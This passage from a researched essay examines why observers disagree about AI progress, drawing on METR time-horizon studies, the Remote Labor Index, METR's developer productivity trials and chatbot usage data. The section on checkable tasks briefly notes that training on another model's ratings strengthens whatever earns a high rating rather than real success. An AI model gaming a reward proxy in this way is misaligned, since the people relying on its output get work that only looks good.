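AI's best results are now far beyond anything in that experiment. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

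One proof found with an expert's guidance can't show how reliable AI is, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) provides something closer to a success rate. It tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to about a day. The agents could use the tools a physicist would have, and an automatic process graded only their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers had first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

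GPT-6 Astra does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which the judges consider its work at least as good. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

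The same model succeeds on 98% of one set of tasks and about 21% of another. Some of this difference comes from how success is judged. A physics answer only has to be correct, while a freelance project has to match a paid professional's work. GPT-6 Astra might score lower if physicists graded its whole argument. *PHYRD* (2026) is a benchmark with 63 problems about deriving published results and 43 about what follows under changed conditions. It is based on the principle that a matching number doesn't show that a derivation is valid. The remaining failures on it include missing arguments as well as bad algebra.

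But the standard can hardly explain everything. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard the group would expect of an employee.

The index also shows how fast AI can improve at open-ended work. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and the top score rose by almost 39 points over about the next year. Anyone who last looked at AI's freelance work in 2025 would now greatly underestimate it.

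### Time horizons in different fields

Percentage scores from different tests are hard to compare because each depends on the test's difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

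METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

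In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

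These figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

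AI performance also varies a lot among tasks of the same length within METR's own collection. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. But among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two programmers who each gave it a different recurring two-hour job could therefore have formed opposite views of the model, and repeating the job wouldn't have corrected either view.

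Agents also seem to have much shorter horizons on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks staff delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with about forty on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose what to delegate and the two figures may come from different models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) matched the models and made a similar comparison at 80% reliability. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

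*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error in METR's human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a serious error, but much too small to produce gaps this large. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The more likely explanation is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people who set the human times also know as little about the background as a new hire would. An employee who knows the project can finish the same work faster, and may also have to meet colleagues' requirements that no test covers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole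 instead of scoring it automatically. So the scoring method can affect how capable AI appears as much as the choice of task does.

### Why checkable tasks pull ahead

Karpathy's explanation was that reinforcement learning works better on checkable tasks, because a computer can pick out the good attempts. For open-ended tasks, developers can try using another model's ratings in place of the real outcome. Training then strengthens whatever earns a high rating, which may not be what makes, say, a business strategy work.

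How hard a task is for people has little to do with how easily a computer can check the result. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives the example of arranging children's summer camps, which requires a parent to fit together dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going. None of that takes much intellect, but it is hard to turn into a reward for training AI. Proving a theorem takes far more intellect, yet a proof checker can verify the result.

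METR's November update tested this contrast within AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and the first was a demanding test because its judges design evaluations for a living. The result is still notable because the same models can finish a week of software work.

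Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They apply this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Most evaluations of how close this is use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on them. If real research is mostly open-ended, those evaluations will make self-improvement look closer than it is. When Kapoor and colleagues first tested frontier agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

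They make a good case that the chasm exists. Whether it is growing depends partly on the scale. If AI's horizon is 40 hours on checkable tasks and one hour on open-ended ones, and both double, the ratio is still 40 to 1, but the difference grows from 39 hours to 78. Measured by success rates, the gap can narrow instead. Once AI gets nearly every checkable task in a collection right, its success rate there can't rise much further, so any progress on open-ended tasks brings the two rates closer. The Remote Labor Index has risen in this way. Kapoor and colleagues wouldn't necessarily object, since they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but two people could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether the gap is growing.

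### Evidence that AI improves at many tasks together

There is good evidence that AI does not perform very unevenly across tasks. Epoch AI has found that models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well on coding and science questions too. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), an analysis for Epoch, found one large factor common to the benchmarks. A smaller second factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

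A general factor of this kind counts against the idea that models specialize, with one good at code and another at essays. If models don't specialize much, people who use stronger models should get better results on nearly every task. That supports Karpathy's claim that it matters which model people use.

A correlation between benchmarks shows that models rank in a similar order on them, not that AI is about equally good at the different tasks. Suppose three models succeed on 50%, 70% and 90% of checkable tasks, and on 25%, 27.5% and 30% of open-ended ones. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet the best model is three times as likely to succeed on a checkable task as on an open-ended one, and it is only five percentage points better than the worst model on open-ended tasks. Part of the correlation between real benchmarks may arise because newer models tend to be better at everything,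 and any two scores that rise over the years will correlate. Most benchmarks also use checkable tasks, so their correlations provide little evidence about the tasks in dispute. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index, but both were among the six models that fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on ordinary office work. The researchers turned 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations into over 12,000 specific assignments. People with experience of the relevant job rated each of the models' answers from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see it, giving over 60,000 ratings in total. A rating of 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits.

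Mertens and colleagues examined whether AI improves in "crashing waves", going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide", getting a little better at many tasks at a time. If progress comes in crashing waves, success rates should fall steeply as tasks get longer. They found a very gradual decline, with AI only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to give a usable answer on a task that took people ten times as long. Newer models had improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

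Differences between fields were moderate too. Among tasks with a substantial written part, the share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Even a lawyer who had seen only legal tasks and a maintenance planner who had seen only maintenance tasks would have seen rates just 19 points apart. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's performance on physics and on freelance work is four times as large. Differences in how easily work can be checked also seem unlikely to explain why law ranked lowest and maintenance highest.

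Part of the contrast with METR probably comes from how much the steps within a task depend on each other. In a long programming task, a mistake in the third step can ruin everything that follows, while a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Mertens and colleagues similarly suggest that the slope of their curve reflects the number of steps that depend on earlier ones.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which AI seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time, which would remove many of the tasks it does worst. The models wrote answers to self-contained assignments, so they didn't have to find missing information or persuade a colleague to help. Jobs often require such things, and freelance projects require at least some of them. The observations end in the third quarter of 2025, before the coding agents that changed many programmers' minds. The study is strong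 evidence that AI is improving at a wide range of written assignments, but much weaker evidence about whole jobs.

The results from Mertens and colleagues can sound both dramatic and modest. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of usable answers from frontier models rose from about 60% to about 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Someone who gave AI ten such tasks a week would have seen failures fall from about four a week to three, and might not have noticed. Yet Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. Both figures are right, because success falls so slowly with task length that a rise of about two percentage points is enough to double the length.

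### What people would see if all tasks improved together

If AI is improving at everything, people who see different tasks should disagree about how good it is, but agree that it is getting better. If someone mostly sees tasks that AI is worse at, AI would do for her later what it already does for others.

If AI's time horizon on one kind of task is *R* times as long as on another, and both double every *d* months, AI's progress on the second kind lags by *d* × log₂*R* months. The table assumes METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months for every kind of work.

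| Work compared with software and similar tasks | Ratio of horizons | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delegated research tasks (The Rundown AI) | about 13 | 13 months |
| Work inside OpenAI, at 80% success (Naam) | 33 | 18 months |
| Work inside Google, at 80% success (Naam) | 41 | 19 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen (METR's 2025 study) | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 months |

On this view, even tasks whose horizons differ a hundredfold are only two years apart. A programmer and a manager who disagree completely about AI today might only be describing different stages of the same process.

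The assumption of equal doubling times may be wrong, however. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend on METR's scale would predict. If that continues, the delay will get longer every year. Equal proportional increases in horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

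People can also miss real improvement when AI still fails nearly all the time. The best agent of October 2025 had a 2.5% success rate on freelance projects. If someone had given it twenty projects, there was a 60% chance that all of them would fail. With an agent half as good, the chance was 78%. If she had tried both, the most likely result was twenty failures each time, and she would have concluded that nothing had changed although the success rate had doubled. With a 41.3% success rate, the chance of twenty failures is about 1 in 40,000. Steady improvement can therefore look to her like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden jump, while someone whose tasks started from a higher success rate noticed the improvement earlier.

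Even when AI improves across many tasks at once, people who see different tasks can still disagree about how fast it is improving and how capable it is. But broad improvement makes careful observers less likely to keep disagreeing about whether it is getting better.

### Whether the unevenness will last

Many people expect AI's weak spots to disappear. Toner describes two common versions of this view. In one, companies will soon be able to hire "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person working from home can do. In the other, AI will learn to do AI research and use that ability to fix its remaining weaknesses. She thinks these people could be right, but argues that the unevenness may well continue, even if AI eventually surpasses people at most things and causes a lot of disruption on the way.

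She gives other reasons besides the difficulty of checking results. In some settings, people try to make the AI fail. Shops that let an agent deal with strangers have this problem, as do armies, but a scientist who uses AI with her own students doesn't. Other work has a physical side even when most of it happens on a screen. An event planner can do a lot by email, but still benefits from walking through the venue.

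The strongest argument on the other side concerns AI research, because success there could remove several of these obstacles at once. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI is slowest to improve at open-ended tasks like deciding what to work on, so the ability that is supposed to remove the unevenness may be one of the last to arrive. However, AI may not need good judgement about which experiments to run if it can compensate by running many of them well.

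Toner describes a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown, a job that involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. A code base is already text that someone can give to a model, but much of what this colleague knows isn't written down. Even a much better AI researcher wouldn't immediately solve this problem, because a more capable model would still have to learn from somebody which documents to ignore. Toner suspects that a system built to do this job for Georgetown would have to be built again for the next university.

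## Which tasks different observers see

AI's uneven performance can make people disagree about its progress only if they see it attempt different tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published data on how people use their chatbots. Most of the data suggests that a typical user rarely sees AI write software, a task at which it has improved unusually fast.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude to do

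*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations: practical guidance (such as workout plans and help with schoolwork), seeking information, and writing. According to the United Nations University, tutoring alone makes up about 10% of all messages. Gizmodo reports that programming's share is 4.2% and that work-related use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27%.

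Most of these tasks are open-ended. Factual questions have right answers, but people who ask them probably don't often check the answers elsewhere. Someone could use ChatGPT every day for a year without seeing a computer check its work.

More recent figures look similar. A study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that 55% to 64% of conversations were personal. In India only 18.5% were for work, probably because the sample was young and included many students. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something, such as a text or an analysis.

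OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out a lot of programming because it excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from its chatbot. If so, programmers and other users increasingly see different products as well as different tasks.

Claude's users are more technical than ChatGPT's. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that about a sixth of conversations in the Claude chatbot and Cowork, an agent for office work, produced code or other technical work. That share, which excludes the coding agent Claude Code, is roughly four times ChatGPT's share for programming, although Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. People in computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of the Claude users Anthropic surveyed, compared with 4% of US employment.

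Averages like these can't prove that individuals see different tasks. If 4.2% of messages are about programming, one user in 24 might ask about nothing else, or every user might ask about it once in 24 messages, in which case everyone would see the same mix of tasks. The first is surely much closer to the truth, since most people have no reason to write code. Chatterji and colleagues also found that work use is more common among educated people in well-paid professions. Habits differ even within an occupation. Anthropic found that the share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men with similar jobs.

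### Who uses the stronger models

Egan and colleagues found that few US consumers pay for AI. Even among Anthropic's users, those who use the strongest models are mostly people who code. In Anthropic's data, Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. The two causes in Karpathy's post, the task and the model, therefore tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one shaped someone's opinion of AI.

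Figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are less complete. Sam Altman wrote on X in August 2025 that 7% of ChatGPT's free users and 24% of its Plus subscribers used one on a given day, up from less than 1% and 7%. Anthropic reports that people turned on extended thinking, Claude's version of this, in 34% of work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations and 31% of those about tasks from the worst-paid third. The difference is small, so at least among people who use Claude for work, reasoning doesn't seem to be confined to tasks from well-paid occupations.

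How much people delegate also affects what they see. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single request. A writer using chat or Cowork therefore sees a tool that needs a dozen corrections, whereas one using Claude Code sees a finished draft. Claude Code's stronger models explain only part of this difference, because people still delegated more in Claude Code when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

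Anthropic linked these usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 people. Those who handed over whole tasks, and those who used Claude Code more, said AI could already do a larger share of their work. The sampling hypothesis predicts this, but Anthropic points out that the causation could be reversed, since people who already trust AI are more willing to delegate to it. The respondents also had different target mixes, since each was rating AI at their own job.

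Their expectations for the next year varied much less. People in jobs where AI already does a lot expected about the same increase as people in jobs where it does little. That fits the broad improvement Mertens and colleagues found in office work and suggests that users' different experiences lead them to disagree more about what AI can do now than about how fast it is improving. But Anthropic surveyed only its own users and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the survey mostly misses people who tried Claude and gave up on it.

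### What staff at AI companies see

Staff at the leading companies can see models that nobody else can test. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. These employees mostly can't share full records of what they have seen, so outsiders must decide how much to trust people whose employers profit from impressive claims. This claim is less obviously promotional than most, because it implies that the product may be too dangerous to sell.

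Even when they use released models, Anthropic employees have unusual working lives. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and US adults many of the same questions. By 2030, 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The survey covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. Staff expected AI to be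 able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US adults with jobs expected 28%.

Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have had different experiences of AI, because both connect AI's effect on their own jobs with unemployment in much the same way. This similarity is good evidence that the groups don't have different theories of the labour market, but weaker evidence for the sampling hypothesis, because people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

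The Korean summary also reports that the two groups rated what AI can do now about equally. If different task samples were the main cause of the gap, the gap should have been largest for present ability. Staff may have seen more improvement because they have watched more versions of the models, including unreleased ones, even though both groups have a similar idea of the present. Alternatively, the gap over 2030 may come mostly from priors. The survey can't separate these explanations.

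### METR's first trial

A pair of trials by METR is the best case study of how the choice of tasks affects people's views of AI. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years, so they knew the code extremely well.

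Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported how long each task took and earned $150 an hour.

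The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased the time tasks took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

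The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well and worked on large, complex projects. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, which suggests that a different list of tasks would have given a different result. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of the tasks.

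### How slow developers and high benchmark scores fit together

These results were hard to reconcile with the benchmarks of the time. On METR's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the tasks that took a person an hour. When METR announced the trial, it offered three possible explanations. The trial might underestimate AI, benchmarks and anecdotes might overestimate it, or all of them might be roughly right, each for a different subset of real tasks.

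A small follow-up tested whether the scoring method mattered. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original programmers' automatic tests 38% of the time, about what its benchmark results would predict, since the tasks took people 1.3 hours on average. METR's staff also read 15 of its attempts and judged that none could be accepted by the project without further work.

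Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair these four, about a third of the time the whole task originally took. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. So an agent can write mostly working code and still leave a lot of work for someone else. However, the two projects have unusually high standards, and METR's staff made these judgements without the projects' maintainers.

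This result complicates the idea that benchmarks and real work consist of different tasks. The trial's tasks were no harder than benchmark tasks when METR scored them the same way, so the difference was in the standard for success. Two people can watch an agent do the same task and record different results because one runs the tests and the other has to maintain the code.

Becker (2025) suggests in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that AI may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before a developer can accept its work without careful checking, although he didn't measure this threshold. An AI that is right 80% of the time will score 80% on a benchmark, but the developer still has to check everything it does. Becker also notes that tasks depend on each other. An agent might do the first of two tasks faster than a person, but if the person has to do the second and needs to know how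 the first was done, it may be quicker to do both by hand.

Anecdotes could come from yet another part of the distribution of tasks, since people choose when to use AI and many of the impressive stories concern new projects. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, make a similar conjecture about the research literature, where some field experiments found that developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. They suggest that AI helps with new code but helps less, or even does harm, with old and complicated code, and that this accounts for most of the disagreement between studies. If they are right, many arguments over whether AI makes programmers faster arise because researchers studied different code. Their explanation is plausible, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test it.

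### The follow-up trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and published the results in February 2026. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
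| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR still thinks it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than the estimates, because tasks that AI would have helped with most were missing.

Between 30% and 50% of developers in METR's study said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty, since he might be randomly assigned to work without it. Others didn't join at all, or didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

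Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. A developer might have nine two-hour tasks, on each of which AI saves 4%, and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If he submits only the nine, the trial finds a saving of 4%. With the tenth included, his total time falls from 38 hours to a little over 19, a saving of 49%. He and the researchers could then disagree completely about how useful AI is, even though neither measured incorrectly.

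TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger. TFD also made a deliberately generous assumption that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them unusually much. The estimated overall saving was still only about 20%. The true saving could be larger, because this estimate extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand.

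The selection of tasks therefore probably changed the follow-up's result. It doesn't explain why the estimate for returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup, because holding back the tasks best suited to AI makes AI look less useful. Better tools are a more likely reason. But task selection may have made the trial worse at measuring AI's usefulness as developers came to depend on AI, and METR has been redesigning the study for this reason.

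### When people misjudge their own tasks

The sampling hypothesis doesn't explain the other main result of the first trial. The developers were wrong about tasks they had done themselves, in code they knew better than almost anyone. Before the trial they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 43 percentage points, and after weeks of direct experience they still overestimated it by 39.

The developers' time forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they misjudged the difference AI made. That difference is harder to observe, because a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, and may have mistaken less effort for less time.

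The tasks gave the developers little information about time saved, so they may have kept their initial expectation without being especially stubborn. Their experience therefore doesn't clearly support the prior hypothesis. For the sampling hypothesis, the result means that we need to know both which tasks someone has seen and whether that person could tell how well AI did on them.

The error was also shared, and people who all overestimate AI's help by the same amount won't disagree because of it. Disagreement arises when one person relies on how the work felt and another on measured time. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, both staff and other workers reported their own time savings, so some of the gap between 59% and 26% could reflect how enthusiastic people are rather than how much time they save.

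### Why benchmarks contain unusual tasks

Many people who write about AI, especially forecasters and policy researchers, rely heavily on benchmarks. According to Understanding AI, most benchmarks, like METR's collection, use tasks that are tidier and easier to verify than much real work. Such tasks are practical because once someone has written an automatic test, anyone can run it cheaply on each new model, whereas expert judges have to be hired again every time.

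This selection affects even attempts to study it. To compare tests with human judgement, METR had to choose programming tasks that already had good tests, which it suspects are more clearly specified than most. AI also tends to improve fastest at such tasks, for the reasons Karpathy gave.

Readers then forget that the tasks were selected. METR found that many people thought its time-horizon study was about all tasks, although it covered only software tasks that a computer could score and discussed this limitation at length. When METR published the developer trial, it worried that people would make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI was useless in general. It considered emphasizing only how much developers had overestimated the speedup, for which the evidence was stronger, but decided that this would downplay a slowdown it had measured. Someone who saw only the studies' headlines could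 have gotten two quite different impressions of AI from the same organization within a few months.

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the well-known generalization that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for AI, and the reverse. This pattern may itself be a result of selection. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that it reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, and many are hard for both, but few researchers study either kind.

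This effect could be strong. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for AI. Difficulty for people then correctly predicts difficulty for AI 80% of the time. If researchers discuss only the last two groups, that prediction is wrong for every task they discuss. The real proportions are unknown, so Narayanan's argument doesn't disprove the paradox, but it does show that a list of striking examples can't establish it.

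Benchmark designers also usually want tasks that current models fail, and they look for new ones once models get nearly everything right. Becker notes that benchmarks now go from informative to saturated quite quickly. Someone who follows benchmarks will therefore repeatedly see low scores become high, which could make progress look faster than it does to someone who gives AI the same ordinary tasks every month. The person with the ordinary tasks may miss real progress on much harder problems.

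Benchmarks can also miss rare failures. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the length of tasks AI can do with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no mistakes in the tasks themselves. A benchmark with fewer or less varied tasks could easily miss the kind of failure that annoys people in daily use. A company that uses an agent ten thousand times a week would see about a hundred failures at 99% reliability.

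### People who stop trying

Disappointment can leave people with a permanently outdated sample. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March called the general problem the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People avoid whatever went badly, so they don't find out if their first experience was unlucky or if things have changed. They return to whatever went well, which gives them a chance to correct an opinion that was too high.

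Suppose that 100 people each give AI two tasks of the same kind, that it succeeds half the time, and that anyone who sees two failures gives up. On average, 25 people will give up. If they began with the noncommittal Beta(1,1) prior used earlier, they now estimate AI's success rate at 25%. Another 25 see two successes and estimate 75%, but they keep giving it tasks and gradually learn that the rate is about 50%, as do the remaining 50.

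Now AI improves and succeeds 90% of the time. If the 75 people who still use it go by recent results, their estimates rise to about 90%. The 25 who gave up still estimate 25%. The gap has grown from 25 percentage points to 65, although everyone began with the same prior and the same kind of task, and nobody has misremembered anything.

More people stop using AI for the tasks it does worse. If people give up when their first two attempts fail, 49 out of 100 will quit at a success rate of 30%, but only four will at 80%. If AI later improves at the harder kind of task, about half of those who tried it will have stopped and won't see the improvement. This could help explain why opinions of AI's open-ended work lag behind its progress, if they do. It also suggests that programmers, who have more early successes, are more likely to notice when AI gets better.

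The example exaggerates in some ways. People hear about AI from friends and the news, their employers may require them to use it, and a famous new release may persuade them to try again. Free users also lose little by making another attempt. The published usage data don't show how many people return to a task that AI once failed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. But that count is cumulative, so it can't fall when someone abandons a task, and OpenAI excluded anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account.

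Usage data and METR's follow-up trial are missing opposite kinds of people. A survey of active AI users leaves out people who gave up on AI, while some of the developers who valued AI most refused to join the trial, in which they might have had to work without it.

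## How people judge unseen tasks from seen ones

Nobody can try AI on every task, so people have to judge AI in general from the tasks they have seen. The sampling hypothesis assumes that they generalize too freely, so that a programmer judges AI on everything else by how it fixes bugs, or a manager by how it writes emails. But in the largest experiment on this, people who saw AI answer one question usually didn't change their minds about how it would do on another.

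### How one answer changes expectations

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The change in their estimate shows how much the model's result on one question affected what they expected on another. The questions came from two benchmarks and covered 79 types of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. The survey didn't name the model, so participants couldn't rely on its reputation.

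The researchers first paired questions at random and collected 8,805 responses. In most of them, the estimate did not change. They then trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change someone's estimate, and mostly used those pairs in later stages. The full set of 18,972 judgments therefore contains far more changed estimates than random pairs would produce.

People changed their minds in fairly predictable ways. The trained model was given two pairs of questions, one that had changed most people's estimates and one that hadn't. From the text and whether the first answer in each pair was right, it could identify the pair that had changed estimates 81% of the time. It predicted that people would generalize from a failure in chemistry to a question about metabolism, but not from a correct answer about a sitcom to arithmetic. People also generalized more from wrong answers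 than from right ones. If AI got a basic question wrong, they tended to doubt it on a hard one, whereas a correct answer to the basic question made little difference.

### Why a stronger model could do worse

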